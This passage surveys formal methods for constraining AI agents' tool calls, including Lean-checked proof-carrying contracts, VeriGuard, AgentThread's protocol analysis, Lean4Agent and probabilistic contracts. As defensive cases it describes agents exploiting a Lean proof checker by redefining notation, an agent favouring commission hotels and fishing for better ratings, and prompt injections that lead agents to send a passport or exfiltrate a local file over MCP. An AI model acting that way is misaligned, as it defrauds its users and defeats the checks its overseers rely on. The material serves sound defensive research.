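This arrangement comes from proof-carrying code, a method that George Necula developed in the 1990s for running programs from untrusted suppliers. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, by Necula and Lee, applies the method to the kernel, the core of an operating system, where a faulty program can do a lot of damage. The kernel's developers publish a safety policy, and a supplier attaches a formal proof that its code obeys it. The kernel checks the proof before running the code. The method needs no cryptography, no trusted third party and no further checks while the code runs.

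The method relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is right. Whoever supplies the proof does the searching, and nobody has to trust them, because an incorrect proof fails the check.

### The travel contract

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, extended this method to tool calls in October. In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which may favour the agency's interests over theirs. The arrangement works like this:

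1. The family and the agency agree on a formal contract with clauses that must be true at every moment. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees. It may send the passport only to the consulate, and every hotel it books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
2. The contract includes a model of each tool, which describes every change that a call might bring about.
3. The agent runs inside the Airlock, a sandbox that holds the passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros. Both parties verify which software the Airlock is running before they sign.
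4. To call a tool, the agent submits the tool's name, the arguments and a Lean proof. The Airlock forms the proof obligation from the contract, the tool's model and the information that the agent can see.
5. If the proof is correct, the Airlock makes the call and returns the result. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent receives an error message and can try again.
6. Once the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent can prove that the goal is met. The Airlock then pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass first, the Airlock refunds the 300 euros.

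The agent can change its plan after every result, because each proof covers only the next call.

### The obligation for a hotel booking

Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros for the first night at Hotel Aurora and wants to book the second night there too. The hotel has a recorded rating of 8.

Let a state s describe everything relevant to the contract, such as the money committed, the bookings, the ratings and the documents sent. View(s) is the part that the agent can see, and C(s) means that all the clauses are true in s. D(i, s, s′) means that, according to the tool's model, a call with arguments i that starts in s may lead to s′, either during the call or at its end. If the agent currently sees v, the obligation is:

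*For every state s of the running contract with View(s) = v and C(s), there is at least one s′ with D(i, s, s′), and every such s′ satisfies C(s′).*

The proof must cover "every state s" because the agent can't see the whole state. The contract hides the contents of the passport, so the proof has to work for any passport. That is easy here because no clause depends on the contents. It would be harder if the contract hid the exact total and the agent could see only that it was at most 1,000 euros. The agent would then have to prove that the booking is safe even if the total is already 1,000 euros, so it could book for at most 1,000 more, even though the real total of 900 leaves room for 1,100.

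The words "every such s′" account for what the hotel might do. It may confirm the booking, reject it or not answer. The Airlock commits the full price before it contacts the hotel, so with a price of m the total is either still 900 or already 900 + m. The first total satisfies the budget clause, and the obligation for that clause therefore reduces to

900 + m ≤ 2,000.

In Lean, the arithmetic for prices of 1,100 and 1,200 could look like this:

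```lean
example : 900 + 1100 ≤ 2000 := by decide
example : 900 + 1200 ≤ 2000 := by decide
```

The command `decide` makes Lean calculate whether the statement is true. Lean accepts the first line and rejects the second, which can't be proved because 2,100 is more than 2,000. The agent can't make the 1,200-euro booking even if the hotel would have rejected it, because the obligation also covers the case where the hotel confirms. The full proof for 1,100 euros must also cover the other clauses, which are simple to prove because the hotel's rating is 8 and the call doesn't send the passport anywhere.

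The requirement that at least one s′ exists excludes calls that the model doesn't cover. Without it, such a call would pass automatically, because there would be no outcomes to check. Ciliberto and colleagues also use this requirement to express preconditions. The model of the `settle` tool has no outcomes until the goal is met, so an agent that claims its fee before then can't prove the obligation.

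### Who forms the statement, and how long a proof lasts

If the agent could choose the statement, it could prove an easier one. Lean lets users define notation, so a submitted file could change what the text of the obligation means and make it trivially true. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents exploited a Lean submission system by changing notation. The Airlock therefore has to build the statement from the contract's own definitions. *SafeVerify*, a program that compares submitted Lean proofs with a given specification, guards against similar tricks, including adding extra axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

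The state can also change while the agent looks for a proof. Meanwhile, the Airlock repeatedly runs a control step, which may wait, correct a problem or end the contract. Each request specifies which view it is based on and how many control steps may pass before the call. The proof must cover every state those steps could lead to, and the request expires if more than that number pass.

A proof also becomes useless as soon as the agent makes another call, so the agent can't use the same view, in which 900 is committed, to justify two bookings of 1,100. This rules out errors like the two simultaneous refunds in the earlier example.

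### Why the clauses stay true

The paper's Theorem 1 guarantees that the clauses are true at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. It depends on four assumptions:

- **A1, sound checking:** if the checker accepts a proof, the statement is true.
- **A2, coverage:** each tool's model includes every state that a real call can lead to, including states in the middle of the call and changes that come from outside.
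- **A3, control:** the contract starts only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and the control steps keep the clauses true.
- **A4, execution integrity:** the Airlock runs one operation at a time, reads the state after each, and runs exactly the call that the agent proved, at most once.

The proof is by induction. By A3, the clauses are true when the contract starts. Suppose they are true when some operation begins. If the operation is a control step, A3 keeps them true. If it is a tool call, then by A4 the Airlock has accepted a proof of the obligation, and by A1 the obligation is true. Every state that the model allows therefore satisfies the clauses, and by A2 the real call can't lead to any other state. The clauses are therefore still true when the next operation begins. The earlier proof about total refunds used the same reasoning, but this one also covers each moment during a call.

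The control step matters most when costs rise by themselves. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs jobs in the cloud within a budget. Suppose that the budget is 100 euros, the jobs cost 2 euros a minute, and stopping them takes up to 10 minutes. The contract then has to reserve the cost of stopping:

bill + 10 × rate ≤ 100.

If the control step waits one minute at a time, it can safely wait while the bill is at most 78 euros, because 78 + 2 × (1 + 10) = 100. Above 78, it has to stop the jobs. The reserve also limits the agent's calls. With a bill of 60 euros, the agent can't prove that it may raise the rate to 5 euros a minute, because 60 + 10 × 5 = 110. A rule that compared only the current bill with the budget would allow this call, and the control step might then be unable to stop the jobs in time.

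### From correct records to correct payments

Theorem 1 is about the state that the tools report and the Airlock records, but the family cares about what the payment provider really charges. The paper adds three assumptions to connect them:

- **A5, fidelity:** the recorded state remains a true description of the world throughout each operation.
- **A6, adequacy:** if the description is true and satisfies the clauses, the world is safe in the sense the parties specified.
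- **A7, isolation:** the agent can affect the world and the records only through calls that the Airlock runs.

For payments, the argument is a chain of inequalities. The charges for each booking are at most the limit that the provider has set for it, and that limit is at most the amount that the Airlock has reserved. Adding these up gives

total charged ≤ total reserved ≤ 2,000.

The Airlock's developers can prove that the software always records the reservation before it asks the provider to authorize a payment, but the provider has to enforce the limits. If the provider lets a hotel exceed its limit by 3%, the Airlock must reserve 1,133 euros for a limit of 1,100. The total would then be 2,033 euros, and the agent could no longer prove that booking safe.

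A tool that reports false effects, like the refund tool that paid 50 and reported 25, defeats both this system and ToolGate. But Ciliberto and colleagues explicitly state the assumption that tools report their effects accurately, so the parties can decide who has to guarantee it.

Isolation is necessary because an agent that had the card number could pay without asking the Airlock. If the tools' models included every payment such an agent might make, they would include payments over the budget, and no call would be provable. With isolation, none of the assumptions depends on the agent's intentions. The parties can assess the Airlock and the tools once and then use any agent, including one an attacker has misled. In the paper's example, an email tells the agent to send the passport to `x@visa.io`. The Airlock doesn't detect the attack, but it blocks the call because the address isn't the consulate's,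 which makes the obligation false.

The theorems don't guarantee that the agent will finish the trip. If there is a deadline, they guarantee that settlement or termination begins in time, but a bank might still fail to complete the transfer. Settlement also depends on what a confirmation means. If a hotel confirms a room and later cancels it, the record of the confirmation remains correct, but the family has no room. The contract can prevent the agency from collecting its fee then only if the hotel really holds confirmed rooms until a stated time and the goal requires that this time has not passed.

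### Experts whose verdicts count as true

Some clauses, such as one requiring that a hotel suit a family, can't be checked with a formula. For these, the parties choose an expert, which can be a person or a language model with a fixed prompt. In the travel contract, a model rates hotels from photos and reviews, and the Airlock records its ratings. The proofs use the recorded ratings as facts.

In the paper's example session, the agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The call fails because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests one and gets a 5. It asks again, hoping for a better result, but receives the recorded 5 because the same hotel and evidence always produce the same rating. The agent then tries Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8.

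Recording the verdict stops the agent from asking repeatedly until it gets the answer it wants. But the proof shows only that the rating is at least 7, and a hotel could write its description to impress the model. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing the expert on borderline and deliberately misleading examples before signing. The expert remains a weak point because it can be the same kind of system that the Airlock is meant to constrain, so an attacker may still be able to get a false rating recorded even if they can't get a false proof accepted.

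### Proved in Lean, untested with agents

Ciliberto and colleagues wrote the definitions in Lean 4 and published checked proofs of their results, along with an implementation. The proofs make a logical mistake in the theorems unlikely, but they can't establish that a particular payment provider respects its limits.

The paper reports no experiments with agents. The travel session is only an illustration, with schematic proof scripts. It is therefore unknown how many tasks an agent could complete inside an Airlock, how often it would fail to find a proof in time, or what resources the proofs would require. The paper recommends measuring all of these, and reporting completed tasks alongside violations so that a system can't score well by refusing everything. Reporting both matters because in LeanGuard's results on DTap, most of the agents' ordinary tasks failed along with the attacks.

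### VeriGuard: proving the policy once

A developer can avoid a new proof for each call by verifying the policy in advance. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, had a language model write both the policy and the conditions for checking it:

1. From a written request, such as a ban on emails to people outside the company, the model writes a Python function that allows or refuses an action. It also writes preconditions and postconditions for this function.
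2. The model lists ambiguities in the request. The user resolves them or, if no user is available, the model picks the most plausible reading.
3. The model writes tests and corrects the function until they pass or it reaches a limit on attempts.
4. Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function satisfies its conditions. If the proof fails, the model uses the error message to revise the function or the conditions.
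5. When the agent proposes an action, a language model reads the agent's input and output and fills in the function's arguments. The function then allows or refuses the action.

For refunds, the postcondition might be that the function allows a call only if `amount` is at most `remaining`. Nagini could prove this for all values. But the last step relies on a language model to provide the values. Suppose that 30 is left to refund and an email in the agent's context claims that 80 is left. If the model copies 80 into `remaining`, the verified function allows a refund of 45, as its postcondition permits. LeanGuard and the Airlock avoid this problem by taking such values from records that the agent can't edit.

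The proof also covers only the function's decisions, not the effects of the calls it allows, so someone still has to show that those calls keep the total within the limit.

| | VeriGuard | Proof-Carrying Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Statement proved | the policy function satisfies its conditions | this call keeps the clauses true |
| When | once, before the agent starts | before every call |
| Who finds the proof | the verifier | the agent, or a prover that works for it |
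| Source of facts during a task | a language model that reads the agent's text | the Airlock's readings of the state |
| Model of each tool's effects | not needed | needed |

Unlike the Airlock, VeriGuard has been tested with agents. On Agent Security Bench, which includes planted instructions and poisoned memories, attacks on agents using Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 49.9% of the time without a defence and never with VeriGuard. A simpler guard that asked a language model whether each action broke the policy also stopped every attack, but agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard (85.1%) than with the simpler guard (68.3%). With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 67.3% and 51.5%.

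The proofs may not be the reason for this advantage. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, attack success fell to 0% before they added formal verification, so the benchmark can't show how much security the proofs contributed. VeriGuard's response to a suspicious tool call greatly affected how many tasks agents completed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 44.6% of tasks when VeriGuard only halted the call, and 63.3% when it also told them which policy they had broken and asked for a new plan.

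### When a proof for each call is worth the cost

The main argument for proving each call is flexibility. To protect the travel budget of 2,000 euros, a cautious author might limit each night to 600 euros, so that three nights cost at most 1,800. This rule would exclude a plan of 900, 500 and 500 euros, although the total is 1,900. With a proof for each call, the agent can choose the prices and the order of the bookings, as long as each new total stays within the budget.

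Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the obligation is the most permissive safe rule, meaning that any other safe rule with the same tool models and the same view allows only calls whose obligation is true. For the budget alone, though, a monitor could apply the same rule by adding the price to the committed total and comparing the result with 2,000, so requiring a proof gives the agent no extra freedom in that case. Proofs are more useful when the exact rule is hard to work out in advance, or when no program can evaluate it in every case.

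A compromise is to have the execution layer produce the proof. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), a formal layer checks a precondition, runs the action, checks a postcondition and issues a Lean certificate for the step. The agent doesn't need to prove anything, but a program must always be able to evaluate both conditions. Like ToolGate, the layer checks the postcondition only after the action has run.

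Some proofs will be harder to find than others. Lean can automatically prove that a call stays within a budget or goes to an approved recipient. For harder clauses, the agent may need a separate prover, and the request may expire before anyone finds a proof, even if one exists. The agent then has to try again or choose another call, so the family may not get its trip even though no call breaks the contract.

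AI systems have become much better at this work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, AI agents wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean to verify the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal. A proof about one hotel booking is far smaller. But the Signal proof was a long project with human reviewers, while an agent in an Airlock needs each proof within a limited number of control steps.

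Modelling the tools may be the larger task. Before the agents could verify Signal's code, they had to describe the processor's instructions, its memory and the behaviour of Linux processes in Lean. Processor makers publish detailed manuals, but few hotels or payment services specify everything that may happen during a call. If the model omits a possible fee, assumption A2 fails, and the agent could prove a booking safe and still exceed the budget. Allowing for fees of any size would avoid this, but then the agent could not prove any booking safe.

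Generated schemas don't solve this problem, because they describe only the arguments. A contract inferred from documentation or traces could serve as a first draft, but a mistake like the one about the calendar search would become a false premise in every proof that used it. So someone would have to check each model against the real service, and again whenever the service changed. Doing this for every tool that AutoMCP generates from GitHub's API would be a huge job, but it may be worth doing for a handful of tools that make payments or send confidential documents, especially if many contracts can use the same models.

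## Combining contracts across tools, protocols and agents

The travel contract covered the whole trip, so each proof only had to show that that contract's clauses were preserved. Most of the other contracts described so far cover a single tool, but an agent's task often needs several tools from different developers. Someone then has to work out what the separate contracts guarantee together.

### Looking up an order, then refunding it

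Hoare's logic has a sequencing rule for combining contracts. If {P} t {Q} and {Q} u {R} are both true, then {P} t; u {R} is true, where "t; u" means running t and then u. Q is both the postcondition of t and the precondition of u.

Suppose a customer wants a refund of everything left on an order. The host calls `lookup_order`, which returns a number named `left`, and passes that number to `refund_order` as the amount.

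| | `lookup_order` | `refund_order`, with amount = left |
|---|---|---|
| Before | the order exists and refunded < paid | 0 < left ≤ paid − refunded |
| After | left = paid − refunded, and left > 0 | refunded′ = refunded + left |

The lookup's postcondition implies the refund's precondition, because `left` is positive and equals paid − refunded. The new total is refunded + (paid − refunded), which is the amount paid. So the two contracts together give

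{the order exists and refunded < paid} lookup; refund {refunded = paid}.

If 80 was paid and 50 has been refunded, the lookup returns 30, and refunding that amount brings the total refunded to 80. This reasoning depends on the host copying the 30 into the refund call. If the model writes the amount itself, it may write 45, so the host has to check the precondition again.

### What a tool leaves unchanged

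Now suppose the agent gives the customer a voucher for 10 between the lookup and the refund. The voucher tool's contract guarantees only that the customer has the voucher afterwards. The refund requires left = paid − refunded, but the voucher tool's postcondition doesn't mention the order, so we can't prove that this equation still holds after the voucher step.

This gap could cost money. If the shop records vouchers as partial refunds, the refunded total is now 60, and a further refund of 30 would bring it to 90 on an order of 80.

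A second rule closes the gap. If {P} t {Q} is true and t changes nothing that a condition F depends on, then {P and F} t {Q and F} is also true. Here F is `left = paid − refunded`, so the voucher tool's contract has to guarantee that the call doesn't change `paid` or `refunded`. Logicians call such a guarantee a frame condition. A blanket guarantee that everything else stays the same is often false, because many tools also update a log or a timestamp.

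Documentation may not specify what a tool leaves unchanged. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) compares benchmark tools with written contracts and records the source of each clause. For `refuel_data`, a tool in τ²-bench, the documentation supported a clause about the error that the tool raises when a check fails. The contract's two frame conditions, which specify what the tool should leave unchanged, had no source, so the researchers had to decide on them. A model that infers contracts from documentation would also have to guess such conditions.

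### Two acceptable calls that disclose a file

A missing frame condition prevents a proof, but combining tools can cause harm even when the proof succeeds. Suppose an agent has one tool that reads files and another that sends messages. After the first call, the agent has the text of a private file. After the second, the recipient has whatever text the agent sent. The sequencing rule correctly shows that the recipient can end up with the private file, and neither contract forbids it.

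*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case of this kind reported by security researchers at Snyk Labs. An agent uses one MCP server to fetch a web page that contains a hidden instruction. The agent follows the instruction, reads a local file through a second server, and sends the contents to the attacker through the first. Every message is well formed, and each server works as intended. The missing rule is that text from the web must not authorize reading a file and sending it out. Neither server's developer can enforce this rule, because each server receives only its own calls.

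The host sees all the calls, so it could label the file's text as private and refuse to send private text to outsiders. But the model can rephrase or encode the text so that the host may not recognize it. To be safe, the host could treat everything the model writes after reading the file as private. The contracts of Xiao and colleagues could express this as a rule about the call history that forbids outside messages after a private read. The rule stops the attack, but it also blocks harmless messages, such as telling a colleague that a meeting has moved.

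A more precise rule would forbid only messages that depend on the file's contents. A monitor can't check for this dependence from one run, because that requires determining whether the agent would have sent the same message if the file had contained something else.

### Translating protocols into TLA+

Zheng and colleagues also examined whether the protocols themselves prevent such combinations. Their system AgentThread, published in June, analyses MCP and four other protocols: the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A), which agents use to delegate tasks to one another; the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which focuses on agents' identities; the Agent Communication Protocol; and the Agent Client Protocol, for coding agents.

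AgentThread translates each protocol into TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the permitted steps between them. A model checker named TLC then explores the states that the system can reach and looks for one that breaks a given condition. Only part of the process is automatic:

| Step | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| 1. Collect the specifications, schemas and code | people |
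| 2. Extract each rule, with its source, the party it binds, and whether it is a "must", "should" or "may" | software drafts, and validators check the form |
| 3. Turn the rules into records of permitted steps and required properties | software drafts with human input, and validators check the form |
| 4. Translate the records into TLA+ | automatic |
| 5. Search for a sequence of steps that breaks a property | automatic |
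| 6. Replay that sequence on real software | automatic, once people have written an adapter |

If a rule has two possible readings, the fourth step includes both, and TLC explores each. The second and third steps are the most likely to introduce errors. The validators can reject a record whose quoted source doesn't exist, but they can't check whether the record captures what the source means.

In the file example, the MCP specification has no rule about reading a file after web content has entered the language model's input. The record therefore marks this step as "not specified", and the TLA+ model permits it.

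### What AgentThread found

Zheng and colleagues applied 11 security checks to each of the five protocols, for a total of 55. Ten didn't apply or weren't checked, 10 passed, and 35 failed. According to the paper's main table, tests on real software confirmed 12 of the failures. A failure isn't always a violation of the protocol, as these examples show:

| Failure | What the protocol requires | Classification |
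|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a tool's output influence the agent | MCP: servers must sanitize output | violation |
| A session ends, but its credentials still work | MCP: only a recommendation to limit their lifetime | missed recommendation |
| An agent passes on more authority than it received | A2A: nothing | the researchers' own requirement |

For the first failure, five planted instructions passed unchanged through MCP's official software kit. Three official example servers also passed on planted instructions, so the failure occurs even if the rule applies only to servers and not to the kit.

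The researchers then modelled eight pairings, including MCP with A2A and one MCP server with another. They checked 43 security conditions, and TLC found counterexamples to 30 of them. In one counterexample, tool output containing a hidden instruction reaches a program that connects MCP to A2A. The instruction leads the program to give another agent more authority than it should have, and neither protocol's log records the whole sequence. None of the protocols assigns responsibility for security to the software that connects it to another protocol.

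These failures occurred under conditions the researchers chose, and they show what the protocols permit, not how often deployed agents fail. The researchers tested most pairings only as formal models. TLC searched sequences of up to 12 operations, so a pass doesn't rule out longer attacks, and testing protocols in pairs can't reveal a failure that needs three. The analysis used the November 2025 version of MCP. The protocol has since become stateless, so the findings about sessions need rechecking.

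### Lean4Agent: checking a workflow before it runs

AgentThread checks the rules between programs. A developer can also check the plan that an agent follows. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, published in June, represent a workflow as a graph of steps in Lean. Each step has an instruction for the model and lists of the variables that it reads and writes. A trajectory is the record of one run through the graph. The checks have three layers:

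1. **Structure.** Lean checks, for example, that an earlier step or an input supplies every variable that a step reads.
2. **Meaning.** A language model writes preconditions and postconditions for each step from its instruction. Lean then checks that earlier steps establish what each later step needs, much as in the sequencing rule.
3. **Trajectory.** After a run, Lean and ordinary programs check which conditions really held, to find the step that failed. A language model judges conditions that no program can check.

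In a refund workflow, the second layer would detect when the step that issues the refund needs the remaining amount but no earlier step provides it.

The second layer assumes that if a step's preconditions are true, the model *can* produce a result that satisfies its postconditions. This is weaker than a Hoare triple, which requires every run that finishes to satisfy the postconditions. Verification therefore shows only that the workflow could succeed if each step goes well. The assumption allows Lean to find errors in the plan without predicting what the model will write.

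To test whether such errors matter, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 generate workflows for two kinds of task. For each kind, they randomly chose three workflows that passed the second layer and three that failed it. These are the average success rates with five models:

| Tasks | Passed verification | Failed verification |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hard software problems | 58.3% | 43.5% |
| 100 questions about AI papers | 36.6% | 27.5% |

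With only three workflows in each group, the better ones may also have differed in ways that Lean didn't check. A repair experiment gives more direct evidence. In one failing workflow, the steps referred to earlier findings but had no access to the earlier conversation. Giving them access made the workflow pass, and success on the software problems rose from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5.

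People found errors in 36 of the 1,460 model-written conditions, and correcting them didn't change whether any workflow passed. For comparison, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to score the workflows without Lean. On the software tasks, it gave the three verified workflows 2, 0 and 8 points, and the three failing ones 4, 5 and 8.

A companion method, LeanEvolve, revises a workflow after a failed run and tries the same problem again. It solved another 7.5% of the software problems, partly because it had an extra attempt and could see test results. On 20 paper questions that agents had got wrong, workflow revisions based on the formal diagnosis solved about 22%, compared with about 15% for revisions by a language model alone.

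### Agent Behavioral Contracts

The assumption that each step can succeed leaves out how often it does. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, proposes contracts that include this probability. They cover a whole session, not a single call, and contain:

- **preconditions**, which must be true when the session starts;
- **hard conditions**, which must be true at every step, such as a spending limit or a ban on revealing personal data;
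- **soft conditions**, which the agent may break briefly, such as maintaining a professional tone;
- **recovery actions** for broken soft conditions, such as rewriting a reply.

An agent satisfies a contract with parameters p, δ and k if, given the preconditions, it meets each of two requirements with probability at least p. The first is that every hard condition holds at every step. The second is that whenever the share of satisfied soft conditions falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps (the recovery window).

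Suppose a contract has ten soft conditions, with p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. The agent may break one soft condition at any time. If it breaks two at once, the share of soft conditions it meets falls to 0.8, and the agent has three steps to bring that share back to 0.9. The whole session must meet this standard with a probability of at least 95%.

Bhardwaj shows how much recovery can help. If an agent complies with probability 0.99 at each of 100 steps, independently, it complies throughout with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If it also recovers from 95% of its violations in time, the probability that it recovers from all of them is at least

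1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95.

The second number is higher partly because a session with several corrected violations counts as a success. Recovery doesn't help with hard conditions. If a shop accepted p = 0.99 for the refund limit, the contract would allow 10 of every 1,000 sessions to exceed that limit. A monitor can enforce the limit exactly, so probabilities make more sense for conditions such as tone, which no program can check reliably.

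In 1,980 test sessions with seven models, agents met between 88% and 100% of the hard conditions. The contracts also detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. But those agents had no way to detect them, so this comparison mainly shows the value of having a detector.

### Ten steps at 95% each

To combine two agents' contracts, Bhardwaj requires that the first agent's postcondition, together with a condition on the handoff, implies the second agent's precondition. The first agent also must not be allowed to do anything the second agent's contract prohibits, and its recovery actions must leave the second agent's precondition true. If both agents and the handoff also succeed independently, multiplying their probabilities of success gives the probability that all three succeed.

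The assumption of independence is often wrong. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, a sequel from August, examine what remains without it. Suppose a task needs ten steps and each succeeds with probability 0.95. If the steps are independent, they all succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Without independence, the result depends on how the failures overlap:

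| Failures | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| never occur on the same task | 0.50 | 0 |
| are independent | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| always occur on the same tasks | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the first row, each step spoils a different 5% of the tasks, so ten steps spoil half of them. No other arrangement is worse. In general, if step i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the probability that all m steps succeed is at least

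p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ − (m − 1), or zero if this is negative.

For ten steps at 0.95, this is 9.5 − 9 = 0.50. For twenty steps, it is zero, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Measuring how often steps succeed together gives a higher lower bound. Suppose three steps each succeed on 60% of tasks. The formula above gives a lower bound of zero. But suppose tests also show that each pair of steps succeeds together on 46.5% of tasks. The 60% of tasks on which the first step succeeds then include the 46.5% on which the second also succeeds and the 46.5% on which the third also succeeds. These two groups must overlap on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of all tasks, so all three steps succeed on at least 33% of tasks.

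For more steps, Bhardwaj and colleagues use a linear program that considers all the ways the steps could succeed and fail together and finds the lowest overall success rate that fits the measurements, allowing for sampling error. With four agents on 717 tasks, measurements of single agents and pairs gave a lower bound of 24.6% on the share of tasks where all four succeeded. Adding measurements of triples raised the bound to 41.2%, while the actual share was 53.3%. Most of the remaining gap came from the allowance for sampling error.

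If a developer can run the whole chain, counting its successes is simpler than solving the linear program. The program is useful when the full chain hasn't run but its parts have run on the same tasks. It needs 2ᵐ variables for m steps, which is 16 for four steps and about a thousand for ten. Fifty steps would need far too many to be practical.

Fitting a standard statistical model of how failures overlap is a shortcut, but it can overstate the success rate. The researchers constructed a case in which the model matched all the measurements of single steps and pairs but gave a success rate of 39%, when the true rate was 33%. With 250 tasks, the fitted model's lower bound was correct in 36% of simulations. With 2,000 tasks, it was correct in only 1%, because the extra data moved the bound closer to the wrong estimate. The linear program's bound was correct in every simulation.

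### When agents fail together

Bhardwaj and colleagues also measured how far real agents depart from independence. In 6,000 retail and financial tasks, one copy of the model mistral-small-24b passed its work to a second copy:

| | If independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 38.1% | 59.7% |
| Both fail | 14.6% | 36.3% |

When at least one of the two copies of a model failed, both failed 90% of the time. Replacing one copy with a model from another company reduced this to 79%. Some of the overlap may come from the second agent receiving bad work from the first, but failures also coincided in experiments where the agents couldn't see each other's output.

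Multiplying the agents' success rates underestimated how often this chain would succeed, because both agents had to succeed and they mostly failed on the same tasks. If a shop instead used a second agent to catch the first one's mistakes, multiplying the failure rates would suggest that both are wrong on 15% of tasks, when the true figure could be more than twice as high. The models in this experiment failed on more than a third of the tasks, so the exact numbers may not apply to stronger models.

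Combining some quantities doesn't require probabilities. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes limits on the tokens, time and money an agent may use. If an agent with a budget of 100 euros gives three helpers 30 euros each, and software enforces each limit, the helpers can't spend more than 90 euros in total, whether or not their failures are correlated.

### Three layers of probabilistic contracts

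Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single safety check can be enough for an agent, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Their example is a robot that visits care-home residents in three rooms and brings them water if needed:

| Layer | When it checks | What it might find |
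|---|---|---|
| User | before observing the world | the plan leaves out bringing water |
| Operational | after observing the world, before acting | a medical procedure has closed Room 15 |
| Functional | while acting | a resident steps into the corridor |

Each layer has an assumption and a guarantee that holds with a measured probability. The user layer's guarantee is the operational layer's assumption, and the operational layer's guarantee is the functional layer's assumption. The probability that all three guarantees hold is

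P(user) × P(operational, given user) × P(functional, given both).

This formula is exact and doesn't assume independence. But each later probability has to come from cases in which the earlier guarantees held, so separate tests of each layer aren't enough. If separate tests give 0.95 for each of three layers, we can safely conclude only that all three guarantees hold together with probability at least 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85.

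The paper also gives a tighter lower bound, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together, but this bound is wrong. If one shared model makes all three layers fail on the same 5% of tasks, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.85 + 3 × 0.05 = 1, although 5% of the tasks are unsafe. The correct formula also subtracts the probability that all three fail together.

The case for three layers is most convincing for robots. A refund agent controls no machinery, and a monitor can check the shop's policy and current records in one step, just before the call. Bensalem and colleagues would reply that any single program covering all three kinds of safety has to contain the three stages internally. That makes their claim harder to refute but also weaker, because a developer could then satisfy it without building three separate layers.

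### When a measured rate no longer applies

The main objection to all these probabilities is that they depend on the mix of cases in the tests. Suppose an agent gets every simple refund request right but only half of the complicated ones. In a test where one request in ten is complicated, it handles 95% of requests correctly. If half of the requests are complicated after a holiday sale, the same agent's success rate falls to 75%.

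An attacker can do more damage by choosing the inputs. An agent may resist 99% of planted instructions in a test, but an attacker who finds one that works can send it repeatedly. Even without knowing which ones work, an attacker who sends 100 different instructions has a 63% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), if each has an independent 1% chance.

Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that their bounds apply only to the tested mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that each model update requires new measurements, and that the steps of an agent's run depend on one another, which violates the assumptions of standard statistical methods.

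One proposed remedy is a contract whose guarantee weakens gradually when its assumption is slightly false. This requires a measure of how far a new situation is from the tested ones. Engineers have such measures for quantities like speed and distance, but nobody has a suitable one for the meaning of a request. For example, "refund 25 to the original card" and "refund 25 to the new card" differ by only one word, but the second may be fraud.

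Ciliberto and colleagues require a proof for each call. These proofs avoid both problems if the tools' models are correct, but they work only for formal conditions. A shop could use them for the refund limit, but it would still have to rely on measurements of how often the agent understands which order the customer means.

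## What a verified contract says about an agent's behaviour

The proofs described so far are about monitors, tool code and single calls. To get from any of them to a conclusion about what an agent will do, someone has to add premises about the system around it. For a shop that wants to rule out excess refunds, the argument has four:

- **Mediation:** every call that could cause a refund passes through the monitor.
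- **True state:** the records that the monitor checked are still correct when the refund takes effect.
- **Faithful tools:** each tool changes only what its contract allows.
- **Right rules:** the contract forbids every outcome that the shop wants to prevent.

Therefore, no such outcome occurs.

Suppose the shop nevertheless refunded 95 on an order of 80. Then some call took the total refunded past 80. By mediation, the monitor allowed that call, so the requested amount was at most paid − refunded according to the records. The records were correct, and the tool was faithful, so it raised the total by exactly the requested amount. The new total was therefore at most 80, which contradicts the assumption that this call took it past 80.

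The argument also depends on the monitor evaluating its rules correctly. Sankar and colleagues proved this for LeanGuard, but their guarantee is also conditional on LeanGuard having an accurate view of the records and every consequential call passing through it. A proof checker can verify the deduction, but it can't establish that a particular shop satisfies the premises. Whether the rules are right depends on what the shop intends, while the other premises are about its software and the services it uses.

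### Every route to the money

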